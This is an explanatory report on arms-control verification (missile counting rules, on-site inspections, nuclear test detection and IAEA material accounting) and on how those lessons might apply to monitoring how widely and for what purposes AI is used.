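# Arms-control verification and the monitoring of widespread AI use

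## What verification is, and what monitoring AI use would involve

Verification is the process by which one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. The term is used mainly in arms control, where the United States, the Soviet Union and later most other states relied on verification to check limits on missiles, nuclear tests and nuclear material. In recent years researchers and some governments have begun to discuss international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and they face the same question of how anyone would know whether others were complying. Most of the discussion concerns building powerful AI models, which requires large and expensive installations. Much less of it concerns how people use AI. That use involves a very large number of small decisions by individuals, firms, public agencies and armed forces, and methods for counting missiles may not work for monitoring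 them.

### The parts of a verification system

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply with an agreement. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) used nearly the same definition, but added that the obligations being verified can also come from sources other than a treaty, such as a Security Council decision. Monitoring is only the gathering of information, by a seismometer, a camera or a human inspector, without the judgement about compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) uses "verification" for both. The distinction is worth keeping for AI use because company logs and surveys already hold a great deal of information about who uses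 AI, but very little of it would let an outsider determine whether anybody was breaking a given rule.

Verification requires a rule about something that leaves evidence. Harack and colleagues count an agreement as verifiable in theory if keeping or breaking it would produce evidence that could reach the other side. A promise about intentions or beliefs fails this test, even if it is sincere. Whether an agreement is verifiable in practice depends on instruments, money and access. Arms-control treaties also carry long lists of definitions because vague terms make cheating easier to hide. According to UNIDIR, a complete ban on a weapon is almost always easier to verify than a limit on its number, since under a ban any single weapon is a violation. This encouraged American and Soviet negotiators to agree on a complete ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1987.

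The next step is a declaration, in which a party reports its own holdings or activities. In a typical arms treaty, it gives the location, number, characteristics and status of the weapons that the treaty limits. The initial declaration sets a baseline, and later ones report changes from it. UNIDIR gives the example of an army that starts with 35,000 troops under a treaty that requires a cut of 10 per cent a year for five years. Each year's figures should show the cut. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it gives inspectors specific statements to check instead of a vague question about what the state has.

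Unilateral methods of checking those statements need no help from the party being checked. States use their own satellites, aircraft, radars and listening stations, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means, and they also draw on intelligence and public sources. Cooperative methods need the other side to take part, for example by exchanging data, admitting inspectors or letting them install cameras. Harack and colleagues call the state that sets out to show its compliance the Prover, and the state or institution that examines the evidence the Verifier. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state plays both roles.

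How much a state can verify without the other side's cooperation depends on what it is looking for. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no cooperative methods because nobody thought a government could build a fleet in secret. Computation is much easier to hide. A satellite can show a data centre and its power lines, but not what the machines inside are calculating. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably verify rules on AI development and deployment by unilateral methods alone.

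Cooperation can also create a security risk, because access sufficient to prove compliance may reveal secrets that an adversary can exploit. An inspector who comes to a military base to count one type of weapon, for example, also sees the rest of the base. This problem is called the transparency-security trade-off. Some treaties allow managed access, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Under managed access, the host may cover unrelated equipment with shrouds or switch off certain computers during a visit.

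An inspector who checks only what a party declares will miss the important item that a cheat leaves off the list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, had to confront this problem in the early 1990s, after the discovery of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq. Until then, its system had been poorly equipped to find undeclared material. Inspectors therefore need to establish that a declaration is both correct and complete. *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, from the Arms Control Association, describes this as verifying that the state has not diverted declared material and has no undeclared material or activities.

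Of the two, completeness is much harder to establish. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. To prove that no team on its territory is working on one, it might have to supply a great deal of evidence of many kinds, and doubt would remain. Inspectors can reduce that doubt if the forbidden activity depends on an input whose total quantity is known, because the more of it they can account for, the less is left for hidden work.

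Finally, someone has to judge the evidence. International agencies may collect and assess it, but the United Nations panel holds that states are ultimately responsible for deciding on compliance. States never have perfect information when they decide. UNIDIR's test is whether a system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. Even weak verification deters violations to some degree, because a violator cannot be sure of escaping notice. It also gives an honest party a regular, official way to show that it has complied.

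How much certainty verification must provide is a political question. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a technical measurement. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

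### How developers make AI models and how others use them

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers create the model by training it, which requires data (such as text or images), algorithms (the code that turns the data into a model) and computing power. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further to shape its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model to do a task, which happens every time a chatbot replies.

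Training and inference leave very different traces. When Harack and colleagues wrote, the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create, and newer ones have probably taken more. A single use of a finished model costs little and, from outside, looks like any other traffic between an office and a data centre. The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear. Reasoning models use extra computation when answering to reach better answers, so a system can gain abilities without a new training run.

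"Compute" is the usual term for the computing power used to train and run AI models, and for the chips that supply it. AI chips are processors designed for this work. They far outperform ordinary processors at it, although the most powerful consumer graphics processors come close. Because chips are physical objects, they are easier to control than data or algorithms, which people can copy.

Some developers publish the parameters of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model, alter it and run it without telling the developer or anyone else. Consumer hardware is enough to run or adapt even a large open model on a small scale, and Harack and colleagues put the cost at only thousands of dollars. If the developer keeps the parameters private, users normally reach the model over the internet, and the developer's or a cloud company's machines may hold a record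 of what they asked.

A provider offers an AI model or service, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. If a hospital buys an AI service to transcribe doctors' notes, the hospital is the deployer and the company that sells the service is the provider. An AI laboratory whose engineers write code with its own model is both. The provider may hold the requests sent to the model without knowing what they were for, while the deployer knows their purpose but may not have kept a record of them.

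### Diffuse adoption

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, distinguishes adoption from diffusion. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, while diffusion is the wider social process through which its use increases. Diffuse adoption, then, is the spread of AI through many separate decisions by individuals and organisations to use it for particular tasks.

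Suppose an insurance company has 400 staff. Several claims handlers paste customers' letters into a chatbot to draft replies, some of them through personal accounts. A programmer installs a coding agent, a program in which a model writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. Then the supplier of the company's office software releases an update that adds a button for summarising every meeting and long email. The board decided none of this, and nobody could say when the company adopted AI. If managers tried to measure how much of the work AI now does, one might count people, another hours and a third documents. If a law required the company to declare its AI use, it would first have to find out what that use was.

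The same difficulty appears at the scale of a country. In August 2024, according to a survey that the Knight essay cites, 40 per cent of adults in the United States used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most of them used it infrequently, so the essay puts the corresponding share of work hours at only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. Both figures are two years old, and today's are almost certainly higher. A rule that counted users would have found AI use to be far more widespread than a rule that counted hours. Comparisons with earlier technologies have the same problem. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent of adults within three years of their first mass-market release, but the essay points out that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using either. Surveys of firms also produce different results,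 partly because their questions differ.

### Three kinds of claim

A rule on AI use would require a state or company to make a claim about itself that others could test. The kind of claim determines what they would have to test.

A claim about totals concerns how much AI an organisation, a sector or a country uses. One possible rule is a ceiling on the share of an AI laboratory's research that AI carries out. Governments might want such a ceiling if they feared that laboratories would hand the development of new models over to existing ones faster than people could supervise. Checking it would require measuring AI's work and the total work in a common unit, which is hard to define. For example, if a model proposes an experiment, a researcher rewrites the proposal and the model then runs it, it is unclear what fraction of the work AI did. ARI, an American advocacy group, has proposed a similar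 rule, but it would require reporting rather than set a limit. Developers would file confidential quarterly disclosures with the federal government on the automation of AI research, centred on metrics that an auditor can check, and would report material changes within four business days.

A claim about practice is a claim that a class of uses meets some condition. Suppose states agreed that a person must review every target an AI system proposes before their forces attack it. An army could comply whether it used AI for ten targets or ten thousand. An inspector could in principle check compliance by examining a random sample of cases, provided there was a complete list to draw from. The inspector might learn from a log that an officer pressed "approve" four seconds after a target appeared on the screen, but could not observe whether the officer weighed the decision. The rule would therefore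 have to require something observable, such as a minimum review time or a written reason for each approval.

A claim of absence is a claim that a prohibited use does not occur at all, for example that nobody breaks a ban on using AI to design pathogens. No number of clean inspections can establish that such a ban holds everywhere, though a single case would show that it has been broken. Bans are generally easier to verify than limits, because an inspector who recognises a forbidden missile knows that it should not be there. This advantage is smaller for AI use, because a vaccine laboratory and somebody planning a weapon could ask a model the same question about how a virus enters human cells.

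No treaty now contains any of these three rules. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids developing biological weapons by any method, which would cover design with AI, but it has no provisions specific to AI and, as Daley notes, still lacks a standing international verification regime. Proposals for new treaties have mostly focused on building models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a range of them and recommends rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold. Daley works through a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Harack and colleagues examine deployment too, but they give more weight to model creation and chip supply because they think states can reach more stable agreements about the sources of a capability than about its later uses. Whether anyone could verify a rule on use is therefore a separate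 question, and the answer may differ for a research ceiling, a review requirement and a ban on pathogen design.

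## How treaties counted missiles and detected nuclear tests

American and Soviet negotiators wanted to limit nuclear warheads, but warheads are easy to hide because they can be moved by truck and stored for years in a bunker. The silo of a long-range missile is much harder to hide. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that a silo for the American Minuteman missile was about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, so digging one left roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth at the site. Bombers, missile submarines and mobile launchers are built in a few plants that the other side can watch by satellite. The first treaties therefore limited missile launchers and bombers, and each government inferred the number of warheads from them.

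### Counting rules

Launchers are a good proxy for warheads only if the other side knows how many warheads each one carries. By the 1970s both countries were fitting single missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. A satellite could photograph the silo but not the warheads under the missile's nose cone. Negotiators responded with counting rules, which assign a number to each visible object regardless of what it holds. Under SALT II (1979), once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type of missile counted as having multiple warheads.

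START I (1991) attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile. In the treaty text reproduced by the human-rights organisation Equipo Nizkor, a new type generally counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had carried in a flight test. A country might test a missile with few warheads and load more later, so the treaty also set a minimum for many new types. The minimum was 40 per cent of the weight the missile could deliver, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type and rounded down. If a missile could deliver 4,000 kilograms and its lightest tested warhead weighed 300 kilograms, it counted as carrying at least five warheads, because 1,600 divided by 300 is 5.3.

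New START (2010) dropped attribution for missiles and counted the reentry vehicles actually mounted on each one. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. For bombers, however, the negotiators kept a convention of counting each one as a single warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so an inspector would have found nothing to count.

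As a result, the treaty's total did not cover all the weapons ready for use. Morić and Korda cite 1,770 deployed American warheads and 1,718 Russian ones. Both figures exceed the treaty limit of 1,550, but they are not evidence of cheating, because independent estimates include weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty left out. A counting rule for AI use would distort the total much more, because a bomber has a known maximum load, whereas a single request to an AI model may be for a spelling correction or may start an agent that works for hours.

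The parties also had to agree on when an object began to count. New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), used moments that an outsider had some chance of observing. A silo became subject to the treaty when workers first installed and closed its door, and a bomber did when its airframe first left the assembly building. A sealed launch canister counted as holding a missile once it left the plant where it was loaded, so nobody had to open it to check.

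### Satellites, data exchanges and notifications

SALT I (1972) and SALT II relied entirely on national technical means (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). These were satellites that photographed silos under construction, radars that tracked test flights, and receivers that picked up telemetry, the performance data a missile transmits as it flies.

This arrangement works only if each side leaves the other's sensors alone. In the SALT agreements, each side therefore promised not to interfere with them, and later treaties repeated the promise. Under New START, each party agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use concealment that would impede verification. A country could still cover equipment at its missile bases and keep weapons in weather shelters.

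Later treaties added an exchange of data. Under New START, each side supplied the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers, updated the data twice a year, and notified the other side of changes in between. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, a permanent code that its owner applied and reported. Inspectors could detect a problem without counting the whole force if they found a code that was not in the database, or the same code in two places.

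Each side knew from the other's notifications where to point its sensors. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and to report when it reached its destination. The Arms Control Association notes that this made satellite monitoring easier. If a satellite had photographed a missile on the road that Russia had not reported, the photograph would have been evidence of a violation.

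### From SALT I to New START

The main limits changed as follows, together with the means of checking them.

| Treaty | Main limits on each side | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | No new construction of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | National technical means only |
| SALT II, signed 1979, never ratified | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250; at most 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads | National technical means only |
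| INF Treaty, signed 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means; monitoring at factory gates; 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for five more |
| START I, signed 1991 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 attributed warheads | National technical means; factory monitoring; up to 28 short-notice inspections a year, including ten of warheads |
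| New START, signed 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not; 1,550 warheads | National technical means; 18 short-notice inspections a year |

The INF Treaty, which covered intermediate-range nuclear forces, introduced on-site inspection because satellites could not confirm that a whole class of missile had been eliminated. The hardest case was the Soviet SS-20, a banned missile with three warheads. Its first stage was similar to that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. Soviet crews moved both types in closed canisters on mobile launchers, so an SS-20 hidden in an SS-25 canister would have looked legal from outside.

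Inspectors placed a neutron detector beside the canister, because opening it would have revealed design secrets. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so their readings differed in strength and pattern, and inspectors could compare them with readings from known missiles. They learned which missile was inside and little else. This is one of the better answers to the transparency-security trade-off in arms control, but it depended on a physical difference between the forbidden missile and the permitted one.

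The factory at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20 missiles and went on to make SS-25s. American inspectors lived outside it and checked what came through the gate. The INF Treaty allowed weight sensors and X-ray scanners at production sites, according to Morić and Korda. The monitoring continued under START I and ended when that treaty expired in 2009.

New START had fewer kinds of inspection than START I, and people disagreed about how much this mattered. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critical assessment, lists twelve types of inspection and exhibition under START I and says that only two of the older treaty's main verification provisions survived relatively intact. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* stresses that New START inspectors checked the actual number of warheads on a missile, whereas START I inspectors checked only that it did not exceed the number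 attributed to the missile's type. New START's lower inspection quota also understates the amount of checking, because one visit to a base covered both the declared data on missiles and the warheads on one of them, which START I had divided between separate inspections. But the end of permanent monitoring at Votkinsk was a loss that a 48-hour notification only partly made up for.

### A warhead inspection, step by step

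Suppose Russia had declared that the missile in a particular silo carried four warheads. An American team would land at an agreed airport and, within four hours, name the base it wanted to visit. Morić and Korda report that the host then had one hour to stop movements at the base. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were visits like this one, to bases with deployed weapons. The other eight were for sites with only non-deployed weapons, or for confirming that the host had destroyed or converted equipment.

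At the base, the inspectors choose a missile and must then confirm that their hosts have taken them to the right silo. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the host supplies a satellite-navigation receiver, which the inspectors have already tested at known points and sealed in a case. Its reading must match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, about 370 metres from north to south. The inspectors also read the missile's unique identifier, which the host has copied onto or near the launcher.

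The host then exposes the front section of the missile, either in the silo or at another building. If the crew moves it, the inspectors keep it in sight so that nobody can remove a warhead on the way. A cover hides the design of the reentry vehicles, but each one makes a bump, and the inspectors count the bumps. A fifth bump would mean that Russia's declaration of four was false.

If the host says that one of the bumps is not nuclear, it may use a neutron detector to prove it. To confirm that the detector works, inspectors first take two readings of the natural background radiation, which must differ by no more than 30 per cent of their average. A reading beside the object that is close to the background level supports the host's claim.

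The cover repeatedly caused disputes. Morić and Korda describe Russian complaints that the hard covers on the American Trident II missile might conceal more than eight warheads. Under START I the two sides had worked around a similar problem with the SS-25. Inspectors measured the cover at a demonstration in February 2006, and a US Department of Defense document allowed later covers to differ from those measurements by no more than five per cent, which limited what could fit beneath them.

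Even a perfect inspection established only how many warheads were on one missile on one day, and nobody ever counted all 1,550 warheads. Confidence in the total came from the declared figures, the host's inability to predict which missile the inspectors would choose, and years of visits that turned up no serious discrepancy.

### Detecting nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion releases so much energy that instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect it. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive particles, which winds carry across borders to monitoring stations that collect them on filters. An underground test traps most of this material but sends waves through the rock that seismometers record.

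Compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock, travel faster than shear waves, which move it from side to side. If compressional waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and shear waves at 4.5, a station 1,000 kilometres away records the shear waves about 97 seconds after the compressional ones. The delay gives the distance to the source, and the distances from several stations give its location. The shape of the signal helps to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear and surface waves.

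In the early 1960s seismologists could often tell nuclear tests from earthquakes when the event was large, but not when it was small, so the 1963 talks centred on the number of on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, while the Soviet Union, which saw foreign teams on its territory as an opportunity for spying, offered three. Neither number would have covered every unexplained tremor, so inspections would have worked mainly by deterring a country that could not know which tremors the other side would choose to inspect. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the parties relied on national technical means alone to monitor these environments.

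A later treaty, signed in 1974, limited the size of underground tests to the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. This was harder to check than a ban would have been, because an explosion in hard rock produces a stronger signal than one of the same size in loose, dry ground. A seismologist who did not know the geology could misjudge the explosion's power. In 1988 the two countries let each other's scientists measure an explosion at their test sites, partly to settle such doubts.

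The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network has about 300 stations (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The network uses seismometers, underwater microphones, sensors for low-frequency sound in the air, and detectors for radioactive particles and gases, some of which can leak from an underground test. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but only once it is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Eight of them had not ratified it when Baker wrote, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year.

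Monitoring can support the claim that no one has broken a nuclear test ban, because any test above a certain size sends out a signal that the tester cannot suppress. Very small explosions may still escape detection, as may larger ones in a big underground cavity that muffles the seismic waves. A forbidden request to an AI model sends no comparable signal beyond the machines that process it.

### Violations that governments caught and missed

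Baker reviewed the record of these verification systems and found no known major failures in the strongest ones. He identifies these as the systems for verifying arms limits under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and the global sensor network for detecting nuclear tests. There were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned missile, and the systems detected all of them. Weaker systems did worse, most notably the IAEA's inspections before the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme.

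This record is encouraging, but it rests on few cases. A system that catches only 60 per cent of violations would still catch three out of three about a fifth of the time. The record also leaves out undiscovered violations.

The known cases show that detecting a violation does not ensure compliance. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. INF inspections had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from national intelligence. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own, the treaty's commission could not resolve the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments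 should raise such concerns early and in private, because positions harden once an accusation is public.

Inspections also had gaps that both sides knew about. Morić and Korda report, from the experience of American inspectors, that Russia often had time to drive its mobile launchers out of the base in the hour between the announcement of a New START inspection and the freeze on movement. They add that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better warning sign. If so, much of the value of inspections comes from the routine, since a country with something to hide must either interrupt it or risk continuing it.

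### Effective verification

The standard that American governments called "effective verification" is close to UNIDIR's test of catching a militarily significant violation in time to act. Paul Nitze, a senior American arms negotiator, told the Senate during the INF Treaty debate that the response should also deny the violator any benefit.

Random inspections suit this standard. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly adds warheads to 40 of them. If the other side inspects ten missiles at random each year, the chance of picking at least one of those 40 is about 66 per cent in the first year and about 88 per cent over two years. If only four missiles carry extra warheads, the chance in the first year is about 10 per cent. Small violations will probably go unnoticed, but a few extra warheads make almost no difference between two countries that can each destroy the other. Morić and Korda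 observe that New START's negotiators judged 18 inspections a year sufficient for effective verification, and that this number is not fixed.

A demand for complete certainty would have ruled out every treaty described here. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay for people who work on AI verification, Panda (2026) and coauthor James McKeon warn against worst-case thinking. The more harm a technology might do, the harder it is for governments to stop thinking about the worst case. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a surprise Soviet attack. Uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities can then encourage costly decisions. Panda and McKeon also hold that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, although the available technology also set limits.

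The warning is sound for rules where harm grows with the scale of the violation. A laboratory that exceeded a ceiling on automated research by one per cent would probably gain little, so monitors could tolerate a fairly wide margin of error. The warning applies less well to a ban on using AI to design pathogens, because a single violation could cause the harm, and a system that reliably caught only large-scale cheating would miss it.

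### After New START

New START expired in February 2026, after the one extension it allowed. Its expiry ended the last legal limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, the treaty's promise not to interfere with satellites, and the commission where the two sides discussed problems. Much of the verification had already stopped. Inspections ceased during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

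Satellites and other intelligence filled part of the gap. In January 2025 the State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. That assessment covered only large violations, and it came after years of inspections had given analysts a baseline, which goes out of date. Morić and Korda estimate that the two countries could double their deployed warheads within a few years by loading stored ones onto existing missiles, without building new silos that satellites could find.

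In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Mayhew and colleagues report that nothing had replaced the treaty by April 2026. In late 2025, after New START's inspections had ended, the two countries were still notifying each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits and restore data exchanges and notifications, but do without inspectors. Each side would instead help the other monitor it by satellite, which they call cooperative technical means. The inspecting country would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed overhead. To show the number of warheads, the host would remove the nose cone from a chosen missile and leave the reentry vehicles in view. Crews would paint codes large enough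 to read from orbit on bombers and mobile launchers.

The technology is close to what the plan needs. Commercial satellites produce images with pixels about 30 centimetres across, and a photograph President Trump published in 2019 showed that American spy satellites could achieve 10 centimetres or better. Sharper images would matter, because Morić and Korda could not tell from a commercial image of open submarine tubes whether the objects inside were missiles or protective seals. Timing is less of a problem, because a study from 2000 estimated that loading one large Russian missile into its silo took about 12 hours, and satellites that pass more often than that have a good chance of photographing the cranes and trucks.

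Morić and Korda claim that such a system could eventually approach the confidence that New START provided, but they accept that it would detect less at first. A satellite cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so the number of visible reentry vehicles is only an upper limit on the number of warheads. Warheads in storage are harder to monitor, because satellites do not yet watch any site continuously and a convoy could move a few warheads between passes. Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains or compacted sand across the roads to storage sites, so that a truck would leave marks that a radar satellite could detect later. Like the open silo doors, this would work only as long as the host agreed to it.

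## How inspectors account for nuclear material and check dual-use industry

Inspectors could count missiles because each one is a separate object with its own code. Plutonium and uranium are harder to count because a plant may hold them as powders or liquids, dissolve them, divide them and mix batches. The plant's operator therefore keeps accounts of its material, and IAEA inspectors check whether the accounts are accurate, much as an auditor checks a bank's. The agency calls this work safeguards.

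The legal basis for most safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. States that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. They may still run reactors and enrich uranium, although the same equipment could serve a weapons programme. Technology with both civil and military uses is called dual-use. Mayhew and colleagues cite an American report from 1946, before the IAEA existed, which warned that inspection would be an inadequate safeguard if governments were otherwise free to exploit atomic energy.

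Baker explains that inspectors track nuclear material rather than look for bombs because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon. Designing and assembling the device is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

### The material balance

Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium. It receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, so its books show 520 kg at the end of the year. The operator then stops production, measures everything in the building and finds 518 kg. The IAEA's term for the missing 2 kg is material unaccounted for:

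material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

A gap of 2 kg can arise without theft, because some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and filters, some leaves in the waste, and no measurement is exact. A plant can also remove material and still show no gap. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to hide a removal, such as overstating shipments, understating receipts, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there.

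Inspectors therefore check every term in the balance. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports to the agency. They confirm that the building matches its declared design, because an unreported pipe could carry material past the point where the operator measures it. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory. If they suspect that plants are borrowing material from each other to hide a shortage, they can visit several plants at the same time.

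### Significant quantities and timeliness

The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material, which is the approximate amount at which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when this isotope makes up at least 20 per cent of it, compared with about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. The quantities allow for losses in manufacturing, but they are conventions rather than physical limits. Some critics consider 8 kg too high, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

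Inspectors also need to discover a loss before the state can use the material. The time available depends on the material's form, because a state could shape plutonium metal into bomb parts much faster than it could extract plutonium from spent fuel. The glossary lists estimates of these conversion times, and the agency's traditional goals for detecting a sudden removal roughly match them.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
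|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Even a monthly check of metal could come too late to catch a fully prepared state. A state could also take small amounts throughout the year, which the agency calls protracted diversion. The annual balance is the main defence against this.

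### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, a state would have to empty ten of them, and it might refill them with something of the same weight. Inspectors measure a random sample of the cans, because measuring all 200 would be slow and expensive.

Let N be the number of items in the store, d the number that the state has falsified and n the number that inspectors check. Any one false can has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. If the cans escaped independently of one another, the chance that all d of them escaped would be (1 − n/N)^d. Inspectors decide how large a chance of missing them all they are willing to accept, and call it β. Setting the two equal gives

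(1 − n/N)^d = β

and solving for n gives the sampling rule:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

In this store N is 200 and d is 10. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing every false can, β is 0.05. The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, so n is 200 × 0.259, or 51.8, which rounds up to 52. Inspectors who measure about a quarter of the cans therefore have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one that the state has emptied. The rule gives a slightly larger sample than necessary, because it treats the chances of missing each false can as independent, and they are not quite. An exact calculation gives 51.

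The number of cans inspectors must check depends heavily on how many the state must falsify. If each can held 8 kg, one would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to check 190 of the 200. If the state took a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 cans, a sample of six would probably include one of them, but the instruments would have to be accurate enough to detect that a can was 10 per cent short. Inspectors can also check fewer cans if the agency accepts a greater risk of missing a diversion. The agency's glossary gives the example of checking fresh fuel with a detection probability of only 50 per cent for gross defects. At that level, inspectors could check 14 cans instead of 52.

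The number of cans inspectors must check depends mainly on how rare the false ones are. If one can in every 20 is false, about 60 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding one, however large the store is. If only ten cans in a store of 20,000 are false, inspectors need to check 5,178 for the same chance. A rare forbidden request among millions of AI conversations would be similarly hard to find by sampling.

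The rule also requires a complete sampling frame, the list from which inspectors draw the sample. If the state has 210 cans but lists only 200, inspectors could check every listed can and still miss the other ten. This problem is extreme in some states that have declared little or no nuclear material. The original small quantities protocol, an early standard agreement for such states, suspended both the requirement to submit an initial inventory report and the agency's right to verify it. In August 2025 the IAEA stated that it could no longer draw any conclusion about states that still used this version.

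### The limit set by measurement error

Random checks work well for cans and fuel assemblies. Reprocessing plants are harder to check, because they dissolve spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium, and the material flows through tanks and pipes as a liquid. Japan's plant at Rokkasho has a planned capacity of about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent uncertainty in the annual balance of a plant that size would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a state could remove enough plutonium for a bomb and the gap in the accounts would look like ordinary error.

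The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Suppose 80 kg is the standard deviation, so that about two-thirds of annual balances fall within 80 kg of zero when no material has been taken. If inspectors raised an alarm at 80 kg, they would often accuse honest operators. If they raised it at about 132 kg, false alarms would occur in only 5 per cent of years. With that threshold, they would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft if the state took about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

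Closing the accounts every month would help inspectors detect a sudden removal. The plant would process about 667 kg between balances, and on the same assumptions inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. But a state that took 8 kg over a year would remove only two-thirds of a kilogram a month. Errors can also accumulate, because an instrument that reads slightly high in January will probably still read high in June.

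In 2003 Japan reported a 206 kg gap in the plutonium accounts of an older reprocessing plant at Tokai, about 3 per cent of the plutonium the plant had handled in 25 years of operation. Further analysis reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg, which is still more than seven significant quantities, and nobody found evidence of theft. A count of AI chips would have a similar limit if the forbidden work needed fewer chips than the normal error in the count.

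### Seals and cameras

Inspectors add containment and surveillance because better weighing alone cannot solve this problem. Containment consists of the walls, locked containers and seals that restrict how material can move, and surveillance consists of the cameras and other instruments that record movement between visits. Mayhew and colleagues note that the model safeguards agreement of 1972 explicitly provided for both.

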